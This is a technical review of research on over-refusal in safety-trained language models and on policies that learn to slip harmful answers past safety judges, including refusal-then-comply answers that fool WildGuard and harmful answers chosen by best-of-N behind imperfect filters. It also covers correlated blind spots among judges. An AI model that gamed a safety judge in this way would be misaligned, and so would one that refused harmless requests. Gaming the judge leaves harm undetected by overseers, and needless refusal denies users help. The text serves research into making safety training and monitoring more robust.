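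Tests like XSTest count refusals but don't measure the quality of the answers. A TARS policy answered the football question, but it advised the user to aim for the top of the crossbar and keep their feet still. A refusal benchmark would count this answer as a success. Developers who mix in harmless prompts therefore need to measure usefulness separately, or the policy may replace empty refusals with poor advice.

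*Every Sample Counts* (2026) suggests a stricter form of the same repair, with a separate limit for each training prompt. The probability of a refusal must be low on every safe prompt and high on every unsafe one. Unlike an average, these limits prevent good behaviour on easy questions from making up for refusals on harder ones. But the evaluation identifies refusals by their opening words, such as "I cannot", so it would miss a policy that refused with different phrasing.

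### Rewarding dangerous thoughts and safe answers

A reasoning model can consider why someone might ask a question before deciding whether to refuse. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) argues that current models rarely do this, and that their reasoning often just confirms a decision they have already made. Kim and Kumar gave four open models 1,000 harmful prompts. The models' reasoning seldom explored a harmful course of action, and when it did, the final answer tended to be harmful too.

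Safety Exploration through Adversarial Reasoning (SEAR) is a training method that gives the two parts of an output opposite rewards on harmful prompts. The reward for the reasoning rises as a moderation classifier rates it more harmful, up to a score of 0.3. The reward for the final answer rises as the same classifier rates it safer. On harmless prompts, both parts share a reward for helpfulness. The researchers hope that a model trained to think through the harmful reading of a prompt will be better at telling whether that reading applies.

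Adding the two safety rewards and applying the total to the whole output did not work. The answers quickly became safe, after which training mostly made the reasoning more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made the answers to them less helpful. Kim and Kumar then tried training only on outputs whose answers could still become safer, but the reasoning became less harmful instead. Applying each reward only to its own part of the output solved both problems.

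XSTest, False-Reject and Fortress measure over-refusal, and Fortress's harmless prompts concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. On a score combining the compliance rate on these benchmarks with the rate of successful defence against attacks, SEAR reached 0.930, compared with 0.892 for training with only the answer's safety reward and 0.909 for a TARS model more than four times its size.

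The combined score is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the squared safety and compliance rates, which favours lopsided results. A policy that refused everything would score 0.71, with perfect safety and zero compliance, while a policy with 70% on both would score 0.70. SEAR's lead of 0.038 over the simpler reward is evidence that the method works, but it is impossible to tell from the score alone how much of that lead comes from fewer refusals.

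SEAR was also somewhat harder to mislead when the researchers inserted harmful reasoning written by another model. On one set of harmful prompts, its answers scored 0.901 for safety, compared with 0.869 for the simpler reward. The moderation classifier that scored these answers had also supplied the training reward, so some of this gain may reflect fit to the classifier. SEAR's reasoning also contains harmful ideas, so developers who want to show users the reasoning may prefer the Qwen team's guard-only reward, which required both the reasoning and the answer to be safe.

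### Safe completions

Training can also reward responses that are better than refusals. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method that judges the harm in the answer instead of the intent behind the request. The reward function penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and gives credit for both direct and indirect help. A model can therefore score well by giving general information without dangerous details, or by suggesting a safer way to meet the same need. These replies resemble what Anthropic's researchers had wanted from their "hostage negotiator".

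This removes much of the advantage of a bare refusal. In the example about cleaning products, a useful safety warning and a refusal would both avoid the penalty, but only the warning would score well on helpfulness. The method should help most with dual-use questions, where the same facts could be used for good or harm and a yes-or-no decision excludes a lot of harmless information.

OpenAI tested the method in controlled experiments and by comparing GPT-5, which used it, with the earlier model o3. In both, safety improved on dual-use prompts, the remaining failures were less severe, and helpfulness rose substantially. The controlled experiments are more informative because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways. Human reviewers also preferred the new answers, so the result does not depend only on an automated judge. However, partial answers require finer judgement than refusals, and a policy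 could exploit a severity score that misses dangerous details.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more conservative approach, adjusting a model's internal activations while the model is responding so that refusals include an explanation and constructive alternatives. The method deliberately leaves unchanged which requests the model refuses, so it can make a mistaken refusal more pleasant but will not turn it into an answer.

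### Bad trade-off or gaming?

One could object that most of these policies were doing what their developers wanted rather than gaming the cost model, and that the developers chose the wrong balance between safety and other abilities. Lambert takes roughly this view of the chatbots of 2023, saying that their refusals reflected the balance their developers wanted. Lambert adds that such refusals have since become less prominent, as developers have focused on a narrower set of harms.

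Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers, the guard-only reward did not measure usefulness, and Yao and colleagues deliberately wrote a rule that favoured refusal. The share of harmful prompts in TARS had a smooth effect, which also looks like a trade-off because the researchers could choose how much refusal to accept in return for safety.

But changing the balance cannot repair every refusal. Suppose that a harmful answer to another prompt has a reward of 5 and a cost of +4, and a refusal again has a reward of −1 and a cost of −6. The refusal scores higher only if λ is above 0.6. A λ of 1 would block the harmful answer and still allow the useful answer about cleaning products if the cost model correctly scored that answer at −4. If the cost model wrongly scored it at +1, λ would have to be below 0.57 to allow it, so no single weight could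 allow it and block the harmful answer. The developers would then need a better cost model or a different way of counting cost.

The football refusal fits neither explanation well. The policy had trained only on harmful prompts, so it had never been rewarded for refusing a harmless one. It had learned to refuse in training and did the same with this harmless prompt. Calling this a trade-off is misleading, because the refusal denied the user a useful answer without making anyone safer.

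The repairs also suggest that these policies had not reached the best available balance between safety and refusals. Adding OR-Bench prompts to TARS reduced refusals while maintaining safety, so not every earlier refusal had contributed to safety. The Qwen team's hybrid reward is a more mixed case, because it nearly eliminated refusals but produced a policy somewhat less safe than the guard-only one.

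## Harmful answers that survive training against a safety judge

A policy trained against a safety judge can lower its harm score by becoming safer or by shifting to harmful answers that the judge misses. The judge's scores alone can't distinguish the two cases.

Lee and colleagues designed their study of the commercial judge Jev to tell the two apart. Before training, all of Jev's confident errors were cases where it rated a harmful answer safe, so a policy trained against it had only one kind of confident error to exploit.

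### The judge, the policies and the rewards

Jev is a decision model that reads a text and a question with fixed answers, then returns a probability for each answer without an explanation. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that language-model judges cost 16 to 325 times as much as Jev, while most comparisons showed no significant difference in accuracy. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Jev to detect ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and jailbreaks. Its median AUROC was 0.886, meaning it typically ranked a bad example above a good one about 89% of the time. Jev is a reasonably good judge, so its failures matter in practice.

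Lee and colleagues treated a verdict as confident if Jev's probability of harm was at least 93% or below 7%. They chose this threshold because it was the lowest at which Jev's confident verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 test answers. Developers who use such a judge often send its uncertain verdicts to a stronger model and accept the confident ones. They would therefore accept a harmful answer that Jev rates below 7% without checking it again. We call such answers undetected harm.

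The researchers trained two policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for 300 steps per run. Of the 12,000 training prompts, 40% were harmful, 30% were borderline and 30% were ordinary instructions.

They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares answers to the same prompt, in this case in groups of eight. It turns each answer's reward r into an advantage A, using a formula that Gupta and Joshi (2026) give in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automated rewards:

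A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer in a group of eight earns 1 and the others earn 0, the first has an advantage of about +2.6 and the rest about −0.4. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the judge accepts, including its mistakes.

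Lee and colleagues tried six rewards for answers to harmful prompts:

- **Probability:** one minus Jev's probability of harm
- **Probability with helpfulness:** the same reward, with a helpfulness score added on the other prompts
- **Yes/no:** 1 if Jev's probability of harm is below 50%, and 0 otherwise
- **Delegated:** Jev's probability when it is confident, and a yes/no verdict from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini when it isn't
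- **GPT-4o mini only:** a yes/no verdict from that model on every answer
- **WildGuard:** one minus WildGuard's probability of harm

On borderline and ordinary prompts, every version penalised refusals, so blanket refusal would have lost reward.

Two reference judges, Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, measured the harm but never supplied a reward. Qwen3Guard scored every answer in each run. The researchers counted answers it labeled "controversial" as safe, so that the measurements covered only clear harm.

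### Why the share can rise while the amount falls

Lee and colleagues tracked two quantities:

share = undetected harmful answers / all harmful answers

amount = undetected harmful answers / all answers to harmful prompts

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers to harmful prompts at each of two points in training. At the first, 1,000 answers are harmful and Jev confidently passes 100 of them, which is 10% of the harmful answers and 1% of all answers. At the second, 300 are harmful and Jev confidently passes 60. The share of harmful answers that Jev confidently passes has doubled to 20%, but those answers have fallen to 0.6% of all answers.

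Both detected and undetected harm have fallen, but the harm that Jev detects has fallen faster, so the undetected share has risen. Lee and colleagues call this concentration. A developer who looked only at the share might wrongly conclude that the policy was learning to evade the judge. Lee and colleagues use the term escape for cases where the amount of undetected harm rises.

In the main run with the probability reward, Qwen3Guard labelled 10.3% of answers to harmful prompts as harmful in the first 50 steps and 3.0% in steps 150 to 299. Undetected harmful answers fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all answers to these prompts, but rose from 14.3% to 18.1% of the harmful ones. By our calculation, undetected harm fell by 64% and all other harm by 72%, so training reduced both at almost the same rate.

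A second run with the same settings was less reassuring. The amount of harm that Jev confidently passed fell by only a quarter, from 1.74% to 1.30%, while all other harm fell by more than three-quarters. By the end, Jev was confidently passing nearly a third of the answers that Qwen3Guard labeled harmful.

### What happened under each reward

Eleven runs used Jev's probability as the reward, with or without the helpfulness score. They covered both policies, two versions of Jev and several training settings. The amount of undetected harm fell in all 11 runs by Qwen3Guard's labels, with statistically significant falls in seven, and in 10 runs by gpt-oss's labels. The share rose in nine of the 11 runs by Qwen3Guard's labels, so concentration was the usual result under this reward.

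The table shows the amount of undetected harm before and after training in the Llama runs with the main settings. The last column shows the share of HarmBench's adversarial requests that still drew a harmful answer at the end of training, compared with 28.7% before. Each cell shows results from two runs.

| Reward | Amount according to Qwen3Guard | Amount according to gpt-oss | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
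| Probability | 1.48% → 0.54%; 1.74% → 1.30% | 0.70% → 0.44%; 1.12% → 0.72% | 4.0%; 15.3% |
| Probability with helpfulness | 1.25% → 0.47%; 1.43% → 0.47% | 0.45% → 0.41%; 0.84% → 0.45% | 1.7%; 3.3% |
| Yes/no | 2.41% → 3.93%; 2.00% → 3.74% | 1.42% → 1.98%; 1.49% → 2.16% | 16.3%; 16.7% |
| Delegated | 1.58% → 2.59%; 1.65% → 2.27% | 1.03% → 1.11%; 0.92% → 1.19% | 2.3%; 9.7% |
| GPT-4o mini only | 1.67% → 2.71%; 2.17% → 2.60% | 1.03% → 1.17%; 1.41% → 1.29% | 6.0%; 7.7% |
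| WildGuard | 0.27% → 0.21%; 0.16% → 0.21% | 0.95% → 2.01%; 1.18% → 1.54% | 4.0%; 6.3% |

The yes/no reward came from the same judge but had the opposite effect on undetected harm, which rose by 1.5 points in one run and 1.7 in the other. Both increases were significant. In the first run, total harm as measured by Qwen3Guard fell only from 17.1% to 16.5%, because the rise in undetected harm offset about 70% of the fall in other harm. The problem would not have been visible on HarmBench, where the policy's score improved a good deal.

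Lee and colleagues then split the prompts by topic. In the yes/no runs, undetected harm rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points on medical and mental-health prompts, and by 1.1 and 1.2 points on the rest. Only the increases on health prompts were significant. But health prompts were a tenth of the harmful prompts, so by our calculation they account for a little over a third of the total rise. The researchers made this split after seeing the results, and the change on health prompts was not significant when measured with gpt-oss, so this pattern is best treated as a lead for further work.

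### The disagreement over WildGuard

Two reference judges rated the same answers from both runs that used WildGuard as the reward. The share rated harmful stayed flat under Qwen3Guard but rose under gpt-oss in both runs. The gpt-oss increase was significant in one run, where the share rose from 0.95% to 2.01%.

Most of the answers behind that increase open with a refusal and then supply what the user asked for. Feng and colleagues found WildGuard the easiest guard to mislead with refusal language, so this is roughly what one would expect from a policy trained against it. More surprisingly, Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe, even though inserted refusals had much less effect on its larger version. Some of the rest may have been labelled "controversial", which the study counted as safe.

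Results on the outside benchmarks were also mixed. The WildGuard policies did well on HarmBench, but both ended worse than the untrained policy on StrongREJECT, a similar test that scores how useful an answer is to someone with a harmful aim.

Even by gpt-oss's labels, the policies trained against WildGuard became less harmful overall. The published shares and amounts imply that harmful answers fell from about 10% to 3% of all answers in the run with the significant increase. But WildGuard confidently passed about two-thirds of the remaining harmful answers, up from a tenth, so a developer who used it to monitor this policy would have missed most of them.

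### Two runs per reward

Lee and colleagues ran each main setup twice, with different random seeds, and the paired runs often differed widely. With the probability reward, one Llama policy ended with a HarmBench rate of 4.0% and the other with 15.3%. The second policy's rate had been 1.3% 100 steps earlier. One policy trained on GPT-4o mini's verdicts gave harmful answers to 73% of HarmBench requests at step 100 and to 1.7% at step 200. A developer's view of a reward could therefore depend on when training stopped.

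The amount of undetected harm is probably steadier, because it averages over many steps. But the researchers calculated their confidence intervals by resampling prompts, so the intervals don't show how much a new training run might differ. The fall in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability is fairly convincing, even though those runs share prompts and a judge. The yes/no finding is based on two runs of one policy.

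The Qwen results also weaken the case against yes/no rewards in general. When the researchers trained Qwen on GPT-4o mini's yes/no verdicts, undetected harm fell slightly in both runs. They didn't try Jev's yes/no reward on Qwen.

Some of the safety gains came with a loss of usefulness. Qwen originally refused 18% of OR-Bench's hardest harmless prompts. After training on Jev's probability, the two Qwen policies refused 48% and 77%. Refusing more often would reduce undetected harm even if the policy got no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. On ordinary instructions, a judge preferred the trained Llama policies' answers to the original's only 23% and 34% of the time. With the helpfulness score, these figures rose to 59% and 53%, and undetected harm still fell.

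Both policies are small by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. A larger policy might learn subtler ways to get past a judge, or it might more easily learn to give safe answers that earn full reward. These experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

### Why undetected harm usually shrank

An experiment with deliberately faulty rewards suggests why training against Jev should reduce the harm that Jev misses. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic and rewarded any answer that contained a chosen word, even if the answer was wrong.

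When the faulty reward favoured the word "python", the model learned to write code-like text with invented results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. When the favoured word was "Certainly", the model mostly put it in front of sound reasoning, and its accuracy stopped improving at a middling level. Some favoured phrases that were initially rare and tended to appear in wrong answers became even rarer. The outcome depended on how often the model already produced the rewarded pattern and whether that pattern went with correct answers, and the initial error rate did not predict it.

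Undetected harm was rare in Lee and colleagues' runs, at 1% to 2% of answers in most of the early periods. In both these answers and the harmful answers that Jev catches, the policy complies with a request it should have handled differently. If training makes that kind of compliance less likely, both should decline. An opening refusal followed by compliance is different because a policy can reuse the pattern on almost any prompt. That could explain why undetected harm grew under WildGuard, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

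A probability reward doesn't always prevent exploitation. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies on school mathematics, using a judge's probability that each answer was correct as the reward. One of the weaker judges went from accepting 68% of the smaller policy's test answers to accepting nearly 100%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 9%. Wrong answers that the judge accepted must therefore have risen from at most 67% of all answers to about 91%, which is large-scale escape in Lee and colleagues' terms.

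Policies exploited better judges less. With a seven-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% while accuracy stayed at 33%. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, the rank correlation between judge accuracy and degree of exploitation was −0.69.

The difference between the two studies may come from how easily the policy can earn its reward honestly. A policy facing a dangerous request can nearly always refuse and get almost full marks from Jev, but a weak mathematics model can't get the right answer just by choosing to. When Wang rewarded the smaller policy for correct answers instead, its accuracy did not detectably improve either, so persuading the judge may have been the only way it could raise its score quickly. If this is right, Jev's results may not carry over to tasks where the policy has to be both safe and useful, since a refusal would no longer earn a high reward.

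### Why a yes/no reward may do worse

GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the policy nothing. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the chance of this happening with a yes/no reward, where p is the probability that an answer passes and G is the number of answers in the group:

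p^G + (1 − p)^G

With eight answers per group, fewer than 1% of groups are wasted at a pass rate of 50%, compared with 66% at a pass rate of 95% and 92% at 99%. A policy therefore learns less from the judge as its pass rate rises toward 100%. Nie and colleagues also prove that variation in the pass rate between prompts can only raise the average share of wasted groups.

Lee and colleagues found that in their Llama runs, 92% of the groups for harmful prompts had no differences in reward under the yes/no reward, compared with 70% and 75% under the probability reward. The yes/no policies therefore learned from only 8% of these groups, about a third as many as the probability-reward policies did.

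The lost groups matter particularly for undetected harm. Suppose seven answers to a dangerous prompt are clean refusals, and Jev gives each a 0.1% probability of harm. The eighth is subtly harmful, but Jev gives it only 5%. The yes/no reward is 1 for all eight, so nothing discourages the harmful answer. Under the probability reward, the refusals get 0.999 and the harmful answer gets 0.95. The gap is small, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is also small. The harmful answer therefore gets an advantage of about −2.6, as strong a penalty as if Jev had classified it as harmful.

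A probability reward can therefore reduce even the harmful answers that Jev misses, provided that Jev rates them as slightly more harmful than safe ones. If Jev rates them as slightly less harmful, the reward will make them more common.

Lee and colleagues also suggest that yes/no rewards give the remaining groups an oversized signal, since rewards in those groups had a standard deviation of about 0.41, compared with 0.06 with the probability reward. This seems less likely to matter because their training divided by the standard deviation, which should mostly cancel out the difference in scale.

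The lost information doesn't fully explain the increase in undetected harm either. The increase occurred among answers that Jev rated below 7% likely to be harmful. Any answer rated below 50% earned full marks, so the yes/no reward didn't favor higher or lower ratings within that range. If the policy had settled just under 50%, as one might expect, its harmful answers would have counted as uncertain rather than undetected. A yes/no reward with a stricter cut-off, or a reward with three or five levels, might behave differently, but the researchers tested neither.

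An experiment with images shows the harm of discarding detail more clearly. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to draw a box around an object, rewarding either the exact overlap with the correct box or only whether the overlap reached a pass mark. All the versions did about equally well on the easiest test, which required an overlap of 50%. The models trained with a pass mark fell behind on tests stricter than their own mark, because they had received no extra reward for exceeding it. However, the overlap was an exact measurement, so the extra detail was always useful.

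An imperfect judge may make its errors in the finer distinctions of a graded score. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained models to make fewer false statements and got better results from a yes/no reward than from a graded factuality score. An answer earned 1 only if a checker found nothing in it that contradicted documents from the web. The yes/no reward cut false statements in long answers by 39.3%, more than the graded reward did. It lowered the model's score on a test of general helpfulness by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for the graded reward. Chen and colleagues argue that a yes/no reward gives no partial credit for changes of style that could wrongly raise a graded score. In *Echo-N1* (2025), which trained models for empathetic conversation, yes/no rewards also delayed reward hacking.

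These results are compatible with Lee and colleagues' if how useful a graded score is depends on what makes it change. Jev's probabilities were well calibrated on human-labelled answers, so small differences between them may have reflected real differences in harm. Chen and colleagues' yes/no reward was also much stricter than Jev's, because a single contradiction failed an answer. Their graded reward used a different checking procedure. Only Lee and colleagues' comparison kept the judge the same, so it is more direct evidence about safety judges, though their study was smaller.

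### What people found in the undetected answers

All the amounts so far depend on a reference judge being right. To check this, two people labelled 200 answers from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used the probability reward. These included 60 answers that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe or controversial.

People judged eight of those 60 answers (13.3%) harmful. Because the sample is small, the plausible range is 5.0% to 23.3%. Of the 18 answers that Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe, the category used for the amounts in the table, people judged two harmful. The reference judge therefore overstated undetected harm by a factor of roughly seven to nine.

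The human labels are also unreliable. Agreement between the two annotators, measured by Cohen's κ, was 0.21, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed on 29 answers, for which the final label followed one designated annotator. Of the 60 answers, 33.3% would have counted as harmful if a harmful label from either annotator had been enough, and none if both had been required. The answers labelled harmful may therefore be borderline cases on which reasonable people differ, rather than clear harms that Jev missed.

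The audit also found harm that both judges missed. Of 83 substantive answers that both Jev and Qwen3Guard rated safe, people labelled two harmful. Nearly all the answers that both judges passed were plain refusals, so the adjusted rate is only about 0.1%, but this group contains the great majority of all answers. The harm that Qwen3Guard finds and Jev misses also comes to about 0.1% of answers, once Qwen3Guard's figures for the audited runs are scaled down by the human labels. Each estimate rests on two answers, so both are very rough, but the reference judge may find only about half of the harm that Jev misses.

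The annotators saw only answers from the end of training, so their labels can't confirm that undetected harm fell. No one checked the yes/no or WildGuard runs by hand. If Qwen3Guard overcounted harmful answers to the same degree in the yes/no runs, the real increase would be about 0.2 points instead of 1.5 or 1.7. The direction could still be right, because a judge that overcounts equally before and after training will still show a real trend. But a policy trained against one judge may also learn to write borderline answers that a second judge flags and people accept, which would make the trend partly an artefact.

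### Blind spots that judges share

Lee and colleagues tested whether a second, stronger judge would catch harmful answers that Jev missed. They used ten answers from the human audit that Jev had confidently passed but whose final human label was harmful. GPT-4o mini caught none of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both far more capable, each caught the same one. Given how much the annotators disagreed, some of the other nine may not be errors.

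The human-labelled answers used before training give a firmer result. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the 30 harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed, and WildGuard missed 16. If Llama Guard 3's errors had been independent of Jev's, it would have missed about three.

Rao and Callison-Burch found even more overlap on other material, such as essays, dialogues and chemistry answers. In the cases where Jev was most confident and wrong, three inexpensive language models from different companies repeated its error 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated the errors. The overlap is striking because Jev returns a probability directly, while the other models can reason before they answer.

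For safety data specifically, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 compare 300 pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset family behind the Beaver cost models. The correlation ρ between their errors averaged 0.60. The paper converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where n is the actual number:

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

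For three judges, this gives 3 / 2.2, or about 1.4. A majority vote among the three was right 68.0% of the time, slightly less than their individual average of 71%.

Part of this overlap could come from the labels. When a human label is wrong, every good judge will disagree with it, and the study will count this as a shared error. Hossain and colleagues tested this by flipping up to 10% of the labels for a group of weaker models, which hardly changed the correlation. But the weaker models made many errors of their own, so the test is weaker evidence about strong models, whose few errors could more easily come from wrong labels.

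Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar errors, but so do accurate models in general. On a general benchmark, Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from different companies as between models from one company.

The usual safeguard of passing uncertain cases to a second judge cannot catch harmful answers that Jev confidently passes. Among 40 audited answers on which Jev was unsure, people labelled nine harmful. GPT-4o mini caught seven of these but also flagged 58% of the harmless answers, while GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight and flagged 26% of the harmless ones. Raising Jev's confidence threshold from 93% to 99% would have cut its confident misses from 11.2% of harmful answers to 1.9%, but the second judge would then have had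 to review 63% of all answers.

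## Choosing the best of many answers behind an imperfect safety filter

Harmful answers that a safety model wrongly passes can also become more common without any training. Many systems leave the language model unchanged, sample several answers to each prompt and return the one with the highest learned score. This is best-of-N. To add a safety limit, developers can put a guard model in front of the ranking. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse this combination, which they call constrained best-of-N:

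1. Sample N independent answers to the prompt.
2. Discard every answer whose safety score is below a threshold b.
3. Return the remaining answer with the highest reward, or no answer if none remain.

The policy's weights never change, so it can't learn to exploit either model. But as N grows, the software picks the highest-reward answer from a larger set, and that answer may score highly because of an error in the reward model. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker searches by sending many versions of a prompt, whereas here the developer's own software searches through many answers to the user's single prompt.

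### Errors in the filter and errors in the ranking

Wachi and colleagues use the term safety hacking for cases where the procedure returns a harmful answer that passed the filter. Suppose 100 answers pass and two are harmful. Picking one at random would return a harmful answer 2% of the time, but picking the one with the highest reward returns a harmful answer every time if either of the two ranks first. The filter's mistakes put harmful answers into the pool, which the researchers call contamination. Ranking by reward can then return those answers far more often than random picking would, which they call amplification.

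If every answer that passes the filter is harmful, the chosen answer will be harmful however the answers are ranked. This happens less often as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a safe answer. But a larger N may also increase the risk that the ranking picks a harmful answer over a safe one.

### How the risk grows with N

For a given prompt and a reward level t, let a(t) be the chance that a single sampled answer is safe, passes the filter and has a reward above t. Let h(t) be the chance that it is harmful, passes the filter and has a reward above t.

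The procedure is certain to return a harmful answer if at least one harmful answer in the pool scores above t and no safe one does. The chance that N samples contain no such safe answer is (1 − a(t))^N. This includes cases with no such harmful answer either, which have a chance of (1 − a(t) − h(t))^N. Subtracting the second from the first gives a lower bound:

P(harmful answer returned) ≥ (1 − a(t))^N − (1 − a(t) − h(t))^N

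The bound holds for every t, so we can use whichever t makes it highest. If t is the highest reward that any safe answer in the pool can get, a(t) is zero and the bound becomes 1 − (1 − h(t))^N. Suppose h(t) is 0.01, so one sample in 100 is a harmful answer that passes the filter and outscores every safe one. The procedure then returns a harmful answer with probability of about 0.63 at N = 100 and 0.99 at N = 500.

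Safe answers will sometimes score that high too. If a(t) is 0.001 instead of zero, the bound at N = 100 falls only from 63% to 57%.

The same reasoning with the two groups swapped gives an upper bound:

P(harmful answer returned) ≤ 1 − (1 − h(t))^N + (1 − a(t) − h(t))^N

If safe answers can earn higher rewards than any harmful answer in the pool, h(t) is zero for some t, and the bound becomes (1 − a(t))^N. If a(t) is 0.01 there, the risk is at most 37% at N = 100 and 0.7% at N = 500. Raising N can therefore make the system almost always unsafe on one prompt and almost always safe on another, depending on whether harmful or safe answers reach the highest rewards.

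Wachi and colleagues also prove that, under one condition, the probability of returning a harmful answer approaches 1 as N grows. The condition is that we can keep raising t as N grows so that the expected number of safe answers above it shrinks to zero while the expected number of harmful ones grows without limit. This happens, for example, when the reward model's errors follow bell curves with a wider spread for harmful answers than for safe ones. If the condition holds for a fifth of prompts, the overall rate of harmful answers eventually reaches at least a fifth.

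### Why small average errors are not enough

Wachi and colleagues construct a case in which the safety filter and reward model both have tiny average errors, yet choosing the best of many filtered answers fails.

Suppose a policy can give only two answers to a prompt, a safe one 99.9% of the time and a harmful one 0.1% of the time. The filter should score the harmful answer 0 but scores it 0.95, exactly at the threshold. The reward model should score the two answers equally but gives the harmful one 0.1 more. The root-mean-square error is only 0.03 for the filter and 0.003 for the reward model. But the procedure returns the harmful answer whenever it appears in the sample, and the probability of that is 63% at N = 1,000 and 99% at N = 4,600.

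The average error is small because the harmful answer is rare. Selection by the highest reward ignores how rare an answer is, as long as it appears once. In general, if a harmful answer of this kind has probability ε, the number of samples needed to return it with probability 1 − δ is:

N ≥ (1/ε) · ln(1/δ)

If such answers become ten times rarer, the search therefore only has to be ten times larger. Tests by Feng and colleagues showed that real guard models also make far more errors than the one in this example.

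A similar problem arises without a filter. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound on how far the answer from ordinary best-of-N can fall short of a good comparison policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is:

shortfall ≤ C/N + √(N · ε²)

Here ε is the reward model's typical error on the policy's ordinary answers, and C is larger when the policy rarely gives the kind of answer the comparison policy gives. The first term falls as N grows because a good answer is more likely to appear. The second rises because a larger sample includes more unusual answers, on which the reward model is less reliable. If ε is 0.01, the second term is 0.1 at N = 100 and 1 at N = 10,000, the full range of a reward between 0 and 1. In tests on school mathematics, accuracy rose with N and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising.

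Sriraman and Block (2026) are more positive about best-of-N in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They prove that, under mild conditions, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal for win rate, which is measured by comparing answers in pairs. This is a good reason to keep using the method for general quality, but less reassuring about safety, because a policy can win most comparisons and still occasionally give a dangerous answer. The right N may also differ between prompts, and Huang and colleagues point out that developers may have no way to know it.

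### A simulation with known harm

Wachi and colleagues first tested their account in a simulation, where they could set the true harm and reward of every answer. Each sampled answer belonged to one of three groups:

| Group | Share of samples | Passes the filter | True reward | Spread of the reward model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 39% | Yes | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Harmful, wrongly accepted | 1% | Yes | 0.2 | 1.0 |
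| Rejected | 60% | No | 0.5 | 0.2 |

One in 40 of the answers that passed the filter was harmful. These had a much lower true reward than the safe answers and a lower learned reward on average, but the reward model's errors on them were five times as large.

The share of returned answers that were harmful rose from 0.023 at N = 1 to 0.9996 at N = 8,192, while the average true reward fell from 0.786 to 0.200. At the largest N, a typical pool has about 3,200 safe answers and 82 harmful ones. The highest learned reward is around 1.5 among the safe answers and around 2.6 among the harmful ones, because a few large errors are enough for a harmful answer to rank first.

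Three controls support this explanation. When the researchers picked at random from the accepted answers, the harmful share stayed near its starting level, so a larger sample alone did not cause the rise. When they removed the harmful answers that the filter had wrongly accepted, the harmful share was zero at every N. When they reduced the spread of the reward model's errors on harmful answers to match the spread on safe ones, the harmful share fell to zero by N = 32, even though the filter still made mistakes. With an intermediate spread of 0.6, the harmful share was 0.697 at N = 8,192.

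The simulation confirms that the mathematics works as described, but the researchers chose the error sizes, so it can't show whether real reward models make larger errors on harmful answers.

### Tests with language models

For a more realistic test, the researchers used 714 harmful prompts from three public collections and set aside another 179 for choosing settings. They sampled 256 answers to each prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, passing those it rated at least 95% likely to be safe. The first-round Beaver reward model from Safe RLHF ranked those that passed, and the HarmBench classifier, which was not used in the selection, labelled answers harmful or safe.

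They then replaced the Beaver reward model with Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model, and kept the answers, the filter's decisions and the harm labels the same. Separately, they kept the Beaver reward model and used ShieldGemma as the filter. The last two columns divide the harmful answers returned at N = 256 into those with no safe alternative in the pool and those that outscored a safe alternative. The parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.

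| Filter | Reward model | Harmful, N = 1 | Harmful, N = 256 | No safe alternative | Outscored a safe alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma | Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

At N = 1 there is nothing to rank, so the reward model makes no difference. At N = 256, the pool almost always contained a safe answer. With Llama Guard 3 as the filter, a ranking that always put a safe answer first would have cut the harmful rate from 9.1% to 1.6%. With Beaver, the rate rose instead, and nearly all the harmful answers returned had ranked above a safe one.

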